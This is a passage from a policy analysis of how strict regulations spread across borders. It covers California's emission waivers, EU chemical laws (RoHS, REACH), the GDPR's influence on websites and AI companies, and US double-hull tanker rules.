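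The European Union raised its minimum standard by requiring members to apply Euro 1 or its equivalent by 1999, but no international rule required countries outside Europe to adopt their limits. Those countries could in principle have repealed them at any time, yet Saikawa wrote in 2013 that no country had ever done so.

### Congress cancels three waivers

California's position has proved less secure. In 2022 the state adopted Advanced Clean Cars II, which went well beyond exhaust limits. It required zero-emission vehicles and certain plug-in hybrids to make up 35 per cent of new car sales by model year 2026, 68 per cent by 2030 and all of them by 2035, according to the Western Interstate Energy Board's *EV Policies*. Thirteen other states and Washington, D.C. had committed to California's standards, according to *13 States and D.C. Remain Committed to California Emission Standards*, a report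 in the trade magazine Ratchet+Wrench.

Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied for relief from these rules, as Shepardson (2026) reports for Reuters in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*. Carmakers did not ask Congress to extend the rules to the whole country. In California, they could comply everywhere, make two versions or leave the market, but they could also ask the federal government to remove the rule.

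Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which allows it to cancel recent federal regulations with a simple majority in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes. For decades EPA had held that the act did not cover waivers, because a waiver was an order, a decision on one applicant's request, rather than a regulation. In February 2025 the agency reversed its position and sent Congress three waivers, covering Advanced Clean Cars II, zero-emission trucks and pollution from heavy-duty engines. Congress voted to cancel all three in April and May, as DieselNet's *US EPA sends four California waivers to Congress for potential repeal* (2026) records, and President Trump signed the resolutions in June. California and ten other states sued.

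In June 2026 EPA sent Congress four older waivers, including the first for greenhouse gases from cars, granted in 2009, and the one for Advanced Clean Cars I, the predecessor of the cancelled car rules. California sued again. On 2 September Beryl Howell, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the move with a preliminary injunction. She called the agency's past and present positions "irreconcilable", as Mindock reports, and found that California was likely to win.

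The Senate had planned to vote on some of the four waivers in September but did not, and officials say it has effectively run out of time under its rules. On 4 November its Republican leader, John Thune, and other senior Republicans asked an appeals court to overturn Howell's ruling. Shepardson (2026), in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*, reported that the lawsuit over the three waivers cancelled in 2025 was still pending. So California has kept its older car rules for now and lost the newer ones, unless the courts restore them. The older rules face a separate challenge from the federal Transportation Department, which sued in March to have the state's zero-emission and greenhouse gas rules declared illegal, the Miami Herald reported.

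California has started to write a replacement, Advanced Clean Cars III, but it would need a waiver for that too. For now, carmakers are unsure which rules apply. In November 2025 their association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), noted that California was still letting them certify cars to the federal limits instead of its own. The association asked the state to confirm that carmakers would not face penalties for following its emergency rules.

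The cancellation took away California's legal power to keep non-compliant cars out, although its car market was no smaller and its government still wanted strict rules. Bradford counts such power as part of regulatory capacity. The European Union can exclude products on its own authority, but California needs permission from Washington. Frontier-AI laws in American states are similarly vulnerable because Congress could preempt them.

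The other states that had adopted the cancelled standards lost them at the same time, because Section 177 lets them copy only standards covered by a waiver. By adopting the standards, these states had enlarged the market for cleaner cars, but they had not made the rules harder to cancel. A foreign country that had written the same standards into its own law would have kept them.

EPA used other states' adoption of California's rules as an argument against the waivers. In June 2026 it contended that the waivers had "national effects" because they gave California and the states that copied it the force of federal law and displaced the agency's own authority. Opponents of a state's rule have more reason to seek federal help as the rule's influence on the national market grows.

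Still, the arrangement lasted from 1967 to 2025 without Congress cancelling a waiver, and for much of that time federal regulators drew on California's experience. The protection weakened once the survival of waivers began to depend on who controlled the federal government. EPA withdrew parts of the 2013 waiver in 2019, under the first Trump administration, and restored them in 2022, under President Biden. Carmakers have less reason to redesign cars for a rule that may disappear after the next election, even if a court later reinstates it.

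## Hazardous substances in electronics and chemicals: the European rules and their copies

Two European laws on dangerous substances have influenced companies and governments far outside the European Union. The Restriction of Hazardous Substances Directive (RoHS) limits hazardous substances in electronic products, and it has changed products in countries with no such law. The Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals regulation (REACH) mainly requires companies to supply safety data before they sell a chemical. REACH has inspired many foreign laws, but a company can prepare the data for Europe without changing what it sells elsewhere.

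### What the two laws require

The RoHS limits took effect in July 2006. They covered lead, mercury, cadmium, hexavalent chromium (used to protect metal from rust) and two families of flame retardants. The Union later added four chemicals that soften plastic. Cadmium may make up at most 0.01 per cent of the weight of any single material in a product, and the other substances 0.1 per cent. So a laptop fails if the plastic around one wire contains too much cadmium. The directive exempts some uses that have no good substitute.

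REACH came into force in 2007 and requires companies to register any chemical they make or import in quantities of at least a tonne a year with the European Chemicals Agency. Larger volumes require more data. This principle, "no data, no market", puts the burden of proof on companies, as Jones and Burns (2024) explain in *REACHing for divergence*. American law at the time left that burden with the government. A firm introducing a new chemical in the United States had to submit only the data it already had, and safety data existed for only about 15 per cent of chemicals, according to Heyen (2012) in *Influence of the EU Chemicals Regulation on the US Policy Reform Debate*.

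REACH also restricts some chemicals directly. Regulators keep a "candidate list" of substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer. Suppliers must tell business customers if their goods contain more than a small amount of a listed substance. Regulators can then move a substance to a second list, and companies then need permission to keep using it.

### How products changed outside Europe

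Lead was difficult to remove from electronics because manufacturers used it in solder, the metal that joins components to circuit boards. Lead-free solder melts at a higher temperature, so factories had to adjust their equipment and buy components that could withstand the heat. A factory that used both kinds of solder would need separate production lines and stocks of parts, and one mix-up could make a European shipment illegal. Factories therefore had a reason to switch completely, and so did component makers.

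In 2001, before RoHS, Dutch officials enforcing a national law stopped 1.3 million Sony PlayStation consoles because their cables contained too much cadmium. Sony replaced the cables and began checking its suppliers' use of chemicals. Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, wrote in 2007 that all the company's products worldwide complied with RoHS. Bradford also credits European rules with removing soft-plastic toys from McDonald's Happy Meals in the United States.

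A recent survey suggests that such spread is common but far from universal. Kullas, Küsters and Spiegelhalter (2026), in *Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect*, asked 40 companies how often their products had to meet European requirements when sold outside the Union. For environmental requirements, 52.5 per cent answered "always" or "often" and 22.5 per cent "never". The sample is small, and the question covered both cases where local law imposed the European rule and cases where companies applied it without such a law. Seventy per cent of the companies considered the effect a disadvantage overall, mainly because of higher production costs.

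REACH registration spreads less easily. Registering a chemical in Europe does not change it, so registration alone does not make a buyer in Texas safer. Buyers outside Europe benefit only if the data or a European restriction leads the company to replace the substance, or if their own government uses the data.

### What the foreign copies left out

Jones and Burns say that South Korea, Turkey and Switzerland modelled their chemicals laws closely on REACH, and that China, Japan and India borrowed parts of it. Most of the early copies were narrower than the European laws.

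| Law | What it shared with the European law | What it left out at first |
|---|---|---|
| China, electronics (2007) | The six substances | Binding limits, since makers only had to label products and disclose their contents |
| South Korea, electronics (2008) | The six substances and their limits | All but about ten types of product |
| California, electronics (2007) | Limits on the four metals | The flame retardants, and all products except those with screens |
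| South Korea, chemicals (2015) | Registration before sale | Most chemicals already on the market |
| China, new chemicals (2010) | Safety data before sale | Chemicals already on the market |

China and South Korea closed some of the gaps in 2019, when China applied binding limits to 12 types of electronic product and South Korea extended registration to existing chemicals in general. A copy can also be stricter than the original. Heyen noted in 2012 that China required basic data on every new chemical, however little a company made, and a risk assessment above one tonne a year. REACH requires such an assessment only from ten tonnes.

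California's electronics law is the most literal copy. It bans the sale of any screen device that the European directive, RoHS, would bar from Europe because of its heavy metals. Manufacturers that already met RoHS worldwide had to change little to comply. China and South Korea also acted after their exporters had begun to adapt. This order of events fits Vogel's account, but it doesn't by itself prove that exporters asked for the laws.

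No treaty has made either European law an international minimum. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts a much shorter list of long-lasting pollutants, including some of the flame retardants that RoHS restricts. Vogel pointed out in 2013 that the European Union had strongly supported the convention and the United States had not ratified it.

### REACH in American politics

Joanne Scott, a British law professor, traced how REACH entered American debates in *From Brussels with Love* (2009). Much of her evidence came from US states, where campaigners and legislators could use European law as an example and a source of information. A 2008 Maine law on toxic chemicals in children's products required officials to list chemicals of concern, drawing on those that other public authorities had already identified. This let the state use European findings without its own registration system.

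Vogel's theory also predicts that American companies that had paid to comply with REACH would ask Congress for a similar law. Heyen looked for such lobbying in congressional testimony by trade associations and the chemical companies Dow and DuPont, and found none. The companies accepted that American law needed reform but did not want European-style provisions. The head of the soap and detergent makers' association urged Americans not to "do what Europe did".

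The trade figures help explain why. American chemical production was worth €584 billion in 2010. By Heyen's estimate, about €35 billion of it went to the European Union, and REACH covered about half of that, or 3 per cent of production. This figure understates how much American output the REACH data already covered, because data on an exported chemical also apply to the batches sold at home. Still, an American REACH would have required new data on many chemicals that companies had never registered in Europe. German carmakers, by contrast, had already engineered cars to meet California's limits and could sell them at home.

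In 2016 Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. EPA must now decide whether a new chemical is likely to pose an unreasonable risk before a company may make it. The agency must also evaluate existing chemicals in order of priority, and can more easily require companies to test them. But Congress did not adopt "no data, no market". Companies do not have to submit a standard set of data on every chemical, and the government still does most of the work of assessing existing chemicals.

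REACH was therefore not the model for the reform. Heyen records that David Vitter, a Republican senator who later became one of its main sponsors, called a policy modelled on REACH unacceptable because it would threaten innovation. The United States also had strong domestic reasons to act. A court had overturned most of EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, and in 2009 government auditors put the agency's control of toxic chemicals on their list of high-risk programmes.

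European rules probably influenced federal law indirectly, through the states. Vogel observed that the American market was fragmenting as progressive states adopted European-style rules. Chemical companies wanted a single federal system, and the 2016 law limited the states' power to regulate chemicals that EPA had evaluated. The companies wanted to stop stricter state rules from multiplying rather than to burden local rivals.

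### Data that other regulators can use

The safety data that companies produce for REACH can help regulators in other countries even if nobody there adopts the European rules, whereas a limit on lead protects people there only if companies or governments apply it. Once a company has tested a chemical, the European Chemicals Agency publishes the main conclusions from the tests, and officials anywhere can use them to decide which chemicals to examine or restrict.

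However, the companies usually keep control of the full studies. In 2018, EPA's first draft evaluation under the new American law, on a pigment called violet 29, relied on studies that manufacturers had prepared for REACH. EPA at first withheld many of these studies from the public because their owners claimed confidentiality. Disclosure duties, including those now imposed on AI developers, therefore help other governments most when the evidence itself is public.

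### Britain after Brexit

Britain is an unusual test because it started with the same law. When it left the European system in January 2021, it copied REACH into domestic law as UK REACH, which covers England, Scotland and Wales. Northern Ireland still follows the EU version. Ministers promised to keep standards high and said they would not diverge for the sake of it.

British rules soon fell behind the Union's. In the first years after Brexit, the Union adopted eight new restrictions on hazardous chemicals and Britain adopted none, according to IBTimes UK's *UK's post-Brexit chemical regulations raise concerns over public health and environmental safety*. From 2021, Britain added nothing to its list of substances of very high concern, while the Union added 42 to its own, as Iqbal (2026) reports in *UK REACH vs EU REACH*. Jones and Burns attribute much of the gap to a lack of capacity. The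 British regulator had 40 staff and an expected annual budget of £13 million for work that the European agency did with 400 staff and €100 million.

Britain had also lost access to the full registration files. The government estimated in 2022 that registering chemicals again would cost companies between £1.5 billion and £3.5 billion, mostly to buy rights to existing data. It has postponed the deadlines three times, and they now run from 2029 to 2031. It is planning a cheaper system in which companies would submit the European agency's published conclusions instead of the studies behind them. Wildlife and Countryside Link, a coalition of environmental groups, doubts that British officials could then justify a different view of a chemical's hazards. The environment department, Defra, replied that officials classify hazards through a separate process and draw on other evidence.

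The government has since moved closer to the EU's rules again. In February 2026 it adopted a policy of reviewing the EU's additions to its candidate list and copying them where appropriate. Defra's *Approach to the UK REACH candidate list* (2026) cites faster protection, fewer trade barriers and less complexity for business as the reasons. EcoMundo's *UK REACH* (2026) reports that Britain added 15 substances in July, its first additions since Brexit. Britain also plans to adopt six new EU hazard classes, partly to keep its rules consistent with Northern Ireland's, but the public consultation had not begun by late October, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026).

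For five years, British law fell behind European law, even though Europe was a large neighbouring market and British exporters still had to meet its rules. Trade did make separation expensive, which helped to change the policy. People in Britain may have lost less protection than the lists suggest, because most of the chemicals on sale there already have European registrations. But those registrations don't protect people from a substance that Europe restricts and Britain still allows.

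### Technical standards

Laws such as RoHS rely on technical standards, which specify in detail how to test or build a product. These standards can spread separately from the laws. In the survey by Kullas and colleagues, 70 per cent of companies said that Europe's influence on international standards contributed strongly to the spread of its product rules, while only 50 per cent said the same of the rules' strictness. They also cite a count of 5,830 product standards in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc led by Russia, that are identical to European ones.

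In *Soft Power, Hard Standards* (2026), Lucian Cernat and Hannah Preuss looked for European influence in Africa. Claussen (2026), reviewing their work in *International Regulatory Geopolitics*, says they used the notices that governments send to the World Trade Organization when their product rules depart from international standards. In telecommunications equipment, more than half of the African notices used variations on international standards and 34 per cent used African ones. In construction materials, 42 per cent used African standards and 26 per cent used European ones. Cernat and Preuss conclude that Europe has more influence than China in both sectors.

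The figures show that Europe leads China but hardly dominates, since European standards came first in neither sector. They may also understate Europe's influence, because a government that adopts an international standard unchanged need not send a notice, and European experts may have helped write that standard. Claussen raises the same possibility about American experts, whose national standards barely appear in the African notices.

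### Europe slows down

The EU has recently become less willing to tighten its chemicals rules. In April 2026 the European Commission abandoned the full revision of REACH it had promised in 2020. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) describes growing pressure from member states, notably Germany. The decision appears to rule out compulsory registration for polymers, the group of materials that includes plastics. The Commission can still amend the law's technical annexes to demand more data on chemicals made in small amounts.

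The existing duties under REACH remain, so foreign companies must still meet them and other governments can still copy them. A law that ministers approved in November affects products sooner. It delays revised labelling rules for hazardous chemicals from 2028 to 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). It also gives manufacturers more time to withdraw cosmetics that contain certain hazardous substances, according to Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026). A company that sells one formula worldwide can therefore also wait longer to change it outside Europe.

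## Personal data: what the GDPR changed outside Europe

The GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018 and is probably the best-known example of the Brussels effect. Bradford had argued that internet companies would find it difficult and costly to handle data differently in each market. In the weeks before the law took effect, Google, Facebook and Microsoft announced changes for users around the world. Researchers later studied far more companies and found that many limited the new protections to Europeans. Governments have copied European privacy law more widely, though many enforce their versions weakly.

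### What the law requires and whom it binds

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to collect or use personal data. One ground is consent. The company must first clearly describe each use, and the person can withdraw consent at any time. Another ground is the company's "legitimate interests", a phrase that regulators and courts interpret. People can ask to see the data a company holds about them, correct it, have it deleted or take it to a competitor. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires websites to get consent before placing cookies they do not strictly need. Cookies are small files that let a website or an advertising company recognise a returning browser.

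The GDPR binds companies established in the Union, even when the people whose data they handle live elsewhere. A French shop must therefore follow it when handling the data of customers in Texas. The GDPR also binds foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. Only improvements in how foreign companies treat people outside the Union count as de facto spread.

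In 2018 it was hard to tell which foreign websites the GDPR covered. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues explain in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022) that regulators decide case by case whether a foreign website targets Europeans, looking at its language, currency and marketing. Some companies may have followed the law outside Europe because they were unsure whether it applied to them.

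### Microsoft and Facebook in 2018

Microsoft (2018) announced four days before the GDPR took effect that it would extend the regulation's main rights to all its consumer customers worldwide. They could find out what data the company held about them, correct it, delete it and move it elsewhere. More than 1,600 Microsoft engineers had worked on GDPR projects. Much of the cost of this work was one-off, and Microsoft would have paid it even if it had offered the rights only to Europeans.

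Microsoft also had commercial reasons to welcome strict rules. In the same announcement, it advertised its cloud service to other businesses as a cheaper way to comply. It had called for a national American privacy law since 2005, and in November 2019 it promised to honour California's new privacy rights throughout the United States.

Facebook offered the same settings and controls worldwide but did not promise European-style rights everywhere, according to the Associated Press (*Microsoft pledges to extend EU data rights worldwide*, 2018). Its Irish subsidiary had been the legal provider for users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East, which would have brought them under the GDPR. Before the law took effect, Facebook made an American company their provider instead. Frankenreiter reports in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) that some commentators believe Facebook mainly wanted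 to avoid European enforcement over these users. The users were inelastic in Bradford's sense, since they stayed where they were, but Facebook could move their contracts.

Even when Facebook made a promise worldwide, it did not always treat users equally. In April 2018 it said it would use facial recognition only if users turned it on. Europeans had to turn it on, but it was on by default for many Americans. The American government included this in a case against Facebook that ended in a $5 billion settlement in 2019. The United States had no general privacy law like the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission, its consumer protection agency, can act against companies that break their own privacy promises. A voluntary commitment can therefore become partly enforceable in a country that never adopted the foreign rule.

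### What companies promised Americans

Frankenreiter tested whether most American services had followed Google and Facebook in changing their terms worldwide. He collected successive versions of the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019. Popular sites in the United States run by companies outside the European Union made up 357 of them. The other 336 served Germany or the United Kingdom, then still an EU member.

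Between April and July 2018, half of the American privacy policies gained at least 10 per cent new text. Only about 6 per cent of them had grown that much over three months the previous winter. However, much of the new text gave Americans no new rights. Pinterest's American policy listed rights to see, correct and delete data, but only for users in Europe. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European sites but not its American one.

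Researchers read the policies of 150 of the American sites to distinguish new wording from new rights, checking them against nine GDPR requirements, such as a right to deletion. By October 2018 the average policy met 3.0 of the nine for European visitors and 1.2 for American visitors. Fifty-two sites met most of the requirements for Europeans, but only ten did for Americans. In a comparison group of 96 European sites, the average number of requirements met rose from 1.6 in April to 6.1 in October.

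Some protections spread beyond Europe. Of the 150 sites, 44 improved their promises to Americans, while ten weakened them. But most sites that strengthened their policies limited at least some of the new rights to Europeans.

Frankenreiter also found that, among the 70 sites that had strengthened their policies, larger ones were more likely to give everyone the same stronger terms. He estimated that an online shop with a tenth of its users in Europe had a 24 per cent chance of doing so if it had 22 million visits a month, and a 40 per cent chance if it had 113 million. If companies had extended the rights to avoid the cost of running two systems, large sites would have been the most likely to treat Europeans separately, because they can spread the fixed costs of a second system over more users. The share of visitors from Europe had no clear effect.

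Dating and adult sites were especially likely to extend the rights, perhaps because their customers care a great deal about privacy. One with 22 million visits had an estimated 81 per cent chance of doing so. Frankenreiter suggests that large companies may also have wanted to reassure the public or persuade American politicians that a new law was unnecessary. Seventy sites are a small sample for distinguishing between these motives, but the pattern is evidence against the view that companies had no affordable way to separate their users.

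In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) found more evidence of spread. They compared the policies that companies showed to Americans and Europeans, and 75 per cent of companies used the same policy for both. They sampled 177 companies, according to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two researchers. Companies were more likely to offer Americans the protections that cost less to provide, which supports the cost explanation.

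The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A shared policy can still reserve rights for Europeans, as Pinterest's did, or offer little protection to anyone. In Frankenreiter's sample, 92 of the 150 American sites did not favour Europeans, but most of the 92 had added no protections for Europeans or Americans. Davis also told NYU Law that many American policies still fell short of the GDPR and that compliance was imperfect even in Europe.

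In Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's study, having an office in the European Union was the strongest predictor of a company offering Americans GDPR-style terms. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that lawyers in the European office may persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously. This would help explain why companies with similar costs behave differently. But the GDPR also applies when a European office handles Americans' data, so some of these companies may have been complying with the law.

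Companies can also withdraw rights they have granted voluntarily. In April 2018 Airbnb told users in its American policy that they could ask it to erase their personal information. In January 2019 it changed the policy to offer full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

### What websites did

The promises in a company's privacy policy may differ from what its software does, and the company can improve the policy without changing the software. It can limit a right to Europeans with one sentence and a check on the user's location, but it may find it harder to limit a change in its website's design to European visitors. If its engineers remove an advertising tool from the site's code, visitors everywhere benefit, even if nobody updates the policy.

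When a web page loads, it often contacts servers that belong to other companies, which supply advertising, visitor statistics or video and may collect data about the visitor. Peukert and colleagues recorded these contacts for 110,706 websites, usually every two weeks, from May 2017 to November 2018. They divided the sites into four groups by where their owners and audiences were, and estimated how much each group changed when the GDPR took effect.

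| Owner's location | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | European Union | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| European Union | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | European Union | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Websites the GDPR did not cover contacted 2.2 per cent fewer outside domains, a fall less than half as large as in any group it covered. They had contacted about 15 such domains on average, so the fall amounts to roughly one fewer domain for every three websites.

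The fall was also brief. By November 2018 these sites were contacting more outside domains than before the law. Their use of cookies returned to its earlier level by October and then fell again in all four groups. Apple and Mozilla had just released browsers that blocked many tracking cookies, which may explain the second fall. The GDPR could have influenced every group in the study, so the evidence depends on the timing of the changes. The sudden drop in May is hard to explain without the GDPR, but the later changes could have many causes.

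Most of the reduction came from less popular websites, whereas in Frankenreiter's study the most popular sites were the most likely to extend legal rights to everyone. A small site may remove an outside service entirely because it can't afford to manage the legal risk. A large company can keep the service, treat Europeans separately, and gain good publicity by promising legal rights worldwide. The reduction also weakened competition, because Google lost fewer of these contacts than its rivals and gained market share.

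In more recent measurements, popular websites tracked European visitors much less than visitors from elsewhere. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited the same 525 popular websites from servers in ten countries. The sites made 50.5 per cent fewer connections to tracking companies when the visitor came from Germany or Spain than when the visitor came from the other eight countries. Help Net Security's summary of the study, *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*, reports that the average site made 4.2 such connections for a German visitor and 11.7 for a Californian.

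Yu and his co-authors did find some spread beyond Europe. Twenty-eight per cent of the sites showed a cookie banner, which asks visitors about tracking, in all ten countries. About as many showed no banner in any country, and the rest showed one in only some countries, mostly just Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues conclude that European law works mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects Europeans while websites go on tracking people elsewhere. Even the 28 per cent may overstate the spread, because several of the other countries have their own consent laws, which could explain a banner.

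A banner must also work as the law requires if it is to protect visitors. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) found that, in its latest data, 61 per cent of banners in Denmark had an option to reject tracking, but only 42 per cent in France did, although French regulators had imposed €645 million in fines over cookies. A website that uses its European banner worldwide may therefore be using one that breaks European law.

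The gap between German and Californian visitors makes it hard to call online services indivisible. Websites can usually estimate a visitor's country from the IP address and load different software accordingly. Companies may still prefer a single system, but in this industry they can often reverse that choice.

### How far other governments copied the law

Governments have gone further in copying European rules. Graham Greenleaf, who keeps a long-running count, found 172 countries with data-protection laws in early 2025. But he had already counted 120 at the start of 2017, more than a year before the GDPR took effect. The GDPR cannot explain why those 120 countries first adopted a law. Many of them drew on its predecessor, the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995, and some have since revised their laws to match the GDPR more closely.

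European law gives other governments a reason to copy it. Companies may send personal data out of the Union only under certain conditions. If the European Commission decides that another country protects data about as well as the Union does (an "adequacy decision"), companies can send data there without extra safeguards such as special contracts. This makes trade easier for that country's companies, so its government may tighten its law to get an adequacy decision.

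Adequacy decisions probably explain only part of the copying. By 2025 the Commission had approved about 15 countries and territories, including Argentina, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, fewer than one in ten of the countries with data-protection laws. The number of approvals may understate the incentive, because other governments may have copied the GDPR hoping for an approval they never received. But some may have copied it simply because it was a convenient model.

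Adequacy decisions also involve more bargaining than market power alone would suggest. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, questions the common view of the Union as a privacy policeman that acts alone and, according to Frankenreiter, describes the adequacy talks as collaborative. Japan, for example, accepted additional rules for data from Europe. Those rules do not cover data that Japanese companies collect from people in Japan, so part of what the Union obtained protects only people in Europe.

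The incentive has not led the US Congress to pass a general privacy law. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending data to the United States because American law did not protect Europeans well enough. The two sides then negotiated a new arrangement, which the European Commission approved in 2023 and which covers only American companies that sign up to its rules. Several states have passed privacy laws, but California's lets companies track people until they object, whereas European law requires consent first. Davis told NYU Law that voluntary compliance with the GDPR could either help bring about a federal law or make one seem less necessary.

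A copied law may also change little in practice. Brazil's law closely resembles the GDPR, and South Korea, India, Singapore and South Africa also require consent before tracking. Yet Yu and colleagues found that tracking in these five countries was closer to the level in California and Australia than to that in Germany and Spain. Help Net Security reports that only 1.8 per cent of the most popular South Korean websites showed a cookie banner, while 76 per cent connected to at least one tracking company.

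Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. By March 2026 European regulators had imposed 833 fines, totalling €3 billion, for using data without a sufficient legal basis. Brazil's regulator had mostly pursued data breaches, and India, Singapore and South Africa had taken no major action. The explanation is plausible, but the study's ten countries are too few to separate the effect of enforcement from other differences, such as the value of each advertising market. Only Germany and Spain had strong enforcement, and both apply the same European laws.

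Some scholars doubt that the GDPR suits every country that copies it. *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order* (Boshe and Goberna Caride, 2024) discusses this concern for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, where governments have often adopted the European framework with few changes. The GDPR depends on regulators with the staff and expertise to interpret broad terms such as "legitimate interests", and building such a regulator takes a government much longer than copying the text.

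Countries have also agreed on a less demanding international minimum. Convention 108, a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1981, commits its members to basic rules on personal data. Several countries outside Europe have joined, including Argentina, Mexico and Senegal, but the United States and China have not. Governments agreed on a stricter version in 2018, but in 2025 too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

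### The GDPR in the policies of AI companies

Some AI companies have also adopted the GDPR's vocabulary. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers privacy documents from 11 developers of language models in five countries, up to August 2025. Five developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, named a "data controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides how and why to use personal data. OpenAI and Anthropic cited the GDPR's articles on sending data abroad.

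The European Union's newer AI Act had much less visible effect. Tao and colleagues describe only one response to it, from the French company Mistral, which published additional terms on its own and its customers' responsibilities under AI laws. This is weak evidence about the Act's eventual influence, because its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, when the study ended. Most of those duties also concern matters that a privacy policy would not normally cover.

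These companies use the GDPR's vocabulary, but they do not necessarily give everyone European rights. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, and Anthropic's policy has a section for residents of Brazil. In at least one case, though, European pressure seems to have helped users elsewhere. After Italy's data-protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI explained more about how it used personal data and gave users more control over whether it could train models on their conversations. By 2025, both its general and European policies described a way to opt out of training. Once engineers have built such a setting, offering it to everyone costs little.

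### Europe reconsiders its own law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR through a "digital omnibus", a set of amendments to several technology laws, published alongside a plan to delay parts of the AI Act. The GDPR amendments would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company with no realistic way to identify the people described. They would confirm that developers can rely on "legitimate interests" to train AI models on personal data, subject to safeguards. Companies would no longer have to report data breaches to regulators unless the risk to people was high.

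The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments, and it would keep the GDPR's basic structure, including the rights to correct and delete data. If the amendments become law, companies that apply European rules worldwide could reduce protection for all their users at once. Countries with similar laws would not have to follow, and they might even have less reason to, because a country that meets the current standard should find it easier to keep its adequacy decision under a looser one.

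## Oil tankers and ship registries: from one country's port rules to a treaty

Unlike strict rules on car exhaust, chemicals and personal data, which have spread to many countries, a strict rule on oil tankers has become an equally strict worldwide minimum. In August 1990 the United States required tankers in its waters to have double hulls, and by March 1992 the members of the main treaty on pollution from ships had agreed on a similar rule for the world fleet. Under pressure from Europe, they tightened it in 2001 and again in 2003.

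### Choosing a flag

A ship sails under the law of its flag state, the country that registers it. Some countries run open registries, which accept ships from foreign owners in return for fees. Critics call them flags of convenience. American owners began registering ships in Panama after the First World War to escape American regulation, and in Liberia after the Second. *Open Registers* (2026), from the National Maritime Foundation, an Indian think tank, lists lower taxes, cheaper crews and lighter regulation among the attractions. Owners who use a foreign flag also avoid the 50 per cent duty that the United States charges on repairs to American-flagged ships in foreign ports.

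Shipping is therefore prone to the Delaware effect. Owners can change the law that governs a ship without changing how they do business, and a lax registry earns money when they switch to it. In 1999, ships registered in the European Union made up about 15 per cent of the world's tanker capacity, although companies based there controlled about 35 per cent, according to the European Commission's *On the Safety of the Seaborne Oil Trade* (2000). A government that tightened the rules for its own flag risked losing more ships to other registries.

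International rules alone did not solve the problem. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, writes standards for its members' ships but cannot make flag states enforce them. The European Commission complained that unscrupulous owners registered their ships in states that would not insist on full compliance. Owners also earned little extra for running better ships, since charterers paid about the same for old tankers as for new ones.

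An owner can move a tanker's registration to Liberia, but a refinery in Rotterdam still needs its oil delivered to Rotterdam. In Bradford's terms, the registration is elastic and the destination is inelastic. Port rules can therefore limit what an owner gains by changing registries. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a country may set conditions for entering its ports, whatever flag a ship flies, if it publicises them and informs the IMO.

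### The American rule of 1990

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. A single-hull tanker has one layer of steel between its cargo and the sea. A double hull adds a second layer, with a space between them, so a collision or grounding may tear the outer layer without releasing any oil.

The act required double hulls on tankers ordered after 30 June 1990. It phased existing single-hull tankers out of American waters from 1995, according to their age and size. Most large ones had until 2010, or until 2015 if they had a double bottom or double sides. Congress also let single-hull tankers unload at certain offshore sites until 2015.

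These rules also applied to foreign ships. Foreign-owned or foreign-registered tankers carried more than 99 per cent of the crude oil America imported by sea, according to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), an assessment of the act for the American government. The United States then accounted for about 30 per cent of all oil moved by sea.

The National Research Council estimated that a double hull added 9 to 17 per cent to the cost of building a tanker and 5 to 13 per cent to the cost of running it. But a tanker can work for 25 years or more and serve many ports. An owner who ordered a single-hull ship in 1991 would have saved money on construction but given up the American market for the life of the ship. The rule's effect on new ships was therefore hard to confine to American trade.

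Tanker owners were divided. INTERTANKO, the association of independent tanker owners, called the double-hull requirement "inflexible and undesirable" and urged the IMO not to follow it. But some important members had already committed to building large double-hull tankers, and INTERTANKO's history of the period, *Exxon Valdez changes the world*, records their annoyance at the association's continued criticism of the design. Like Vogel's German carmakers, these owners had already accepted a cost that a worldwide rule would impose on their rivals.

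Owners could avoid the American rule much more easily with existing ships, by sending old single-hull tankers to countries that still admitted them. The rule could therefore improve new ships everywhere while pushing the oldest ones towards other countries' coasts. Those countries' governments had a reason to tighten their own rules even if no company asked them to.

### The treaty follows in 1992

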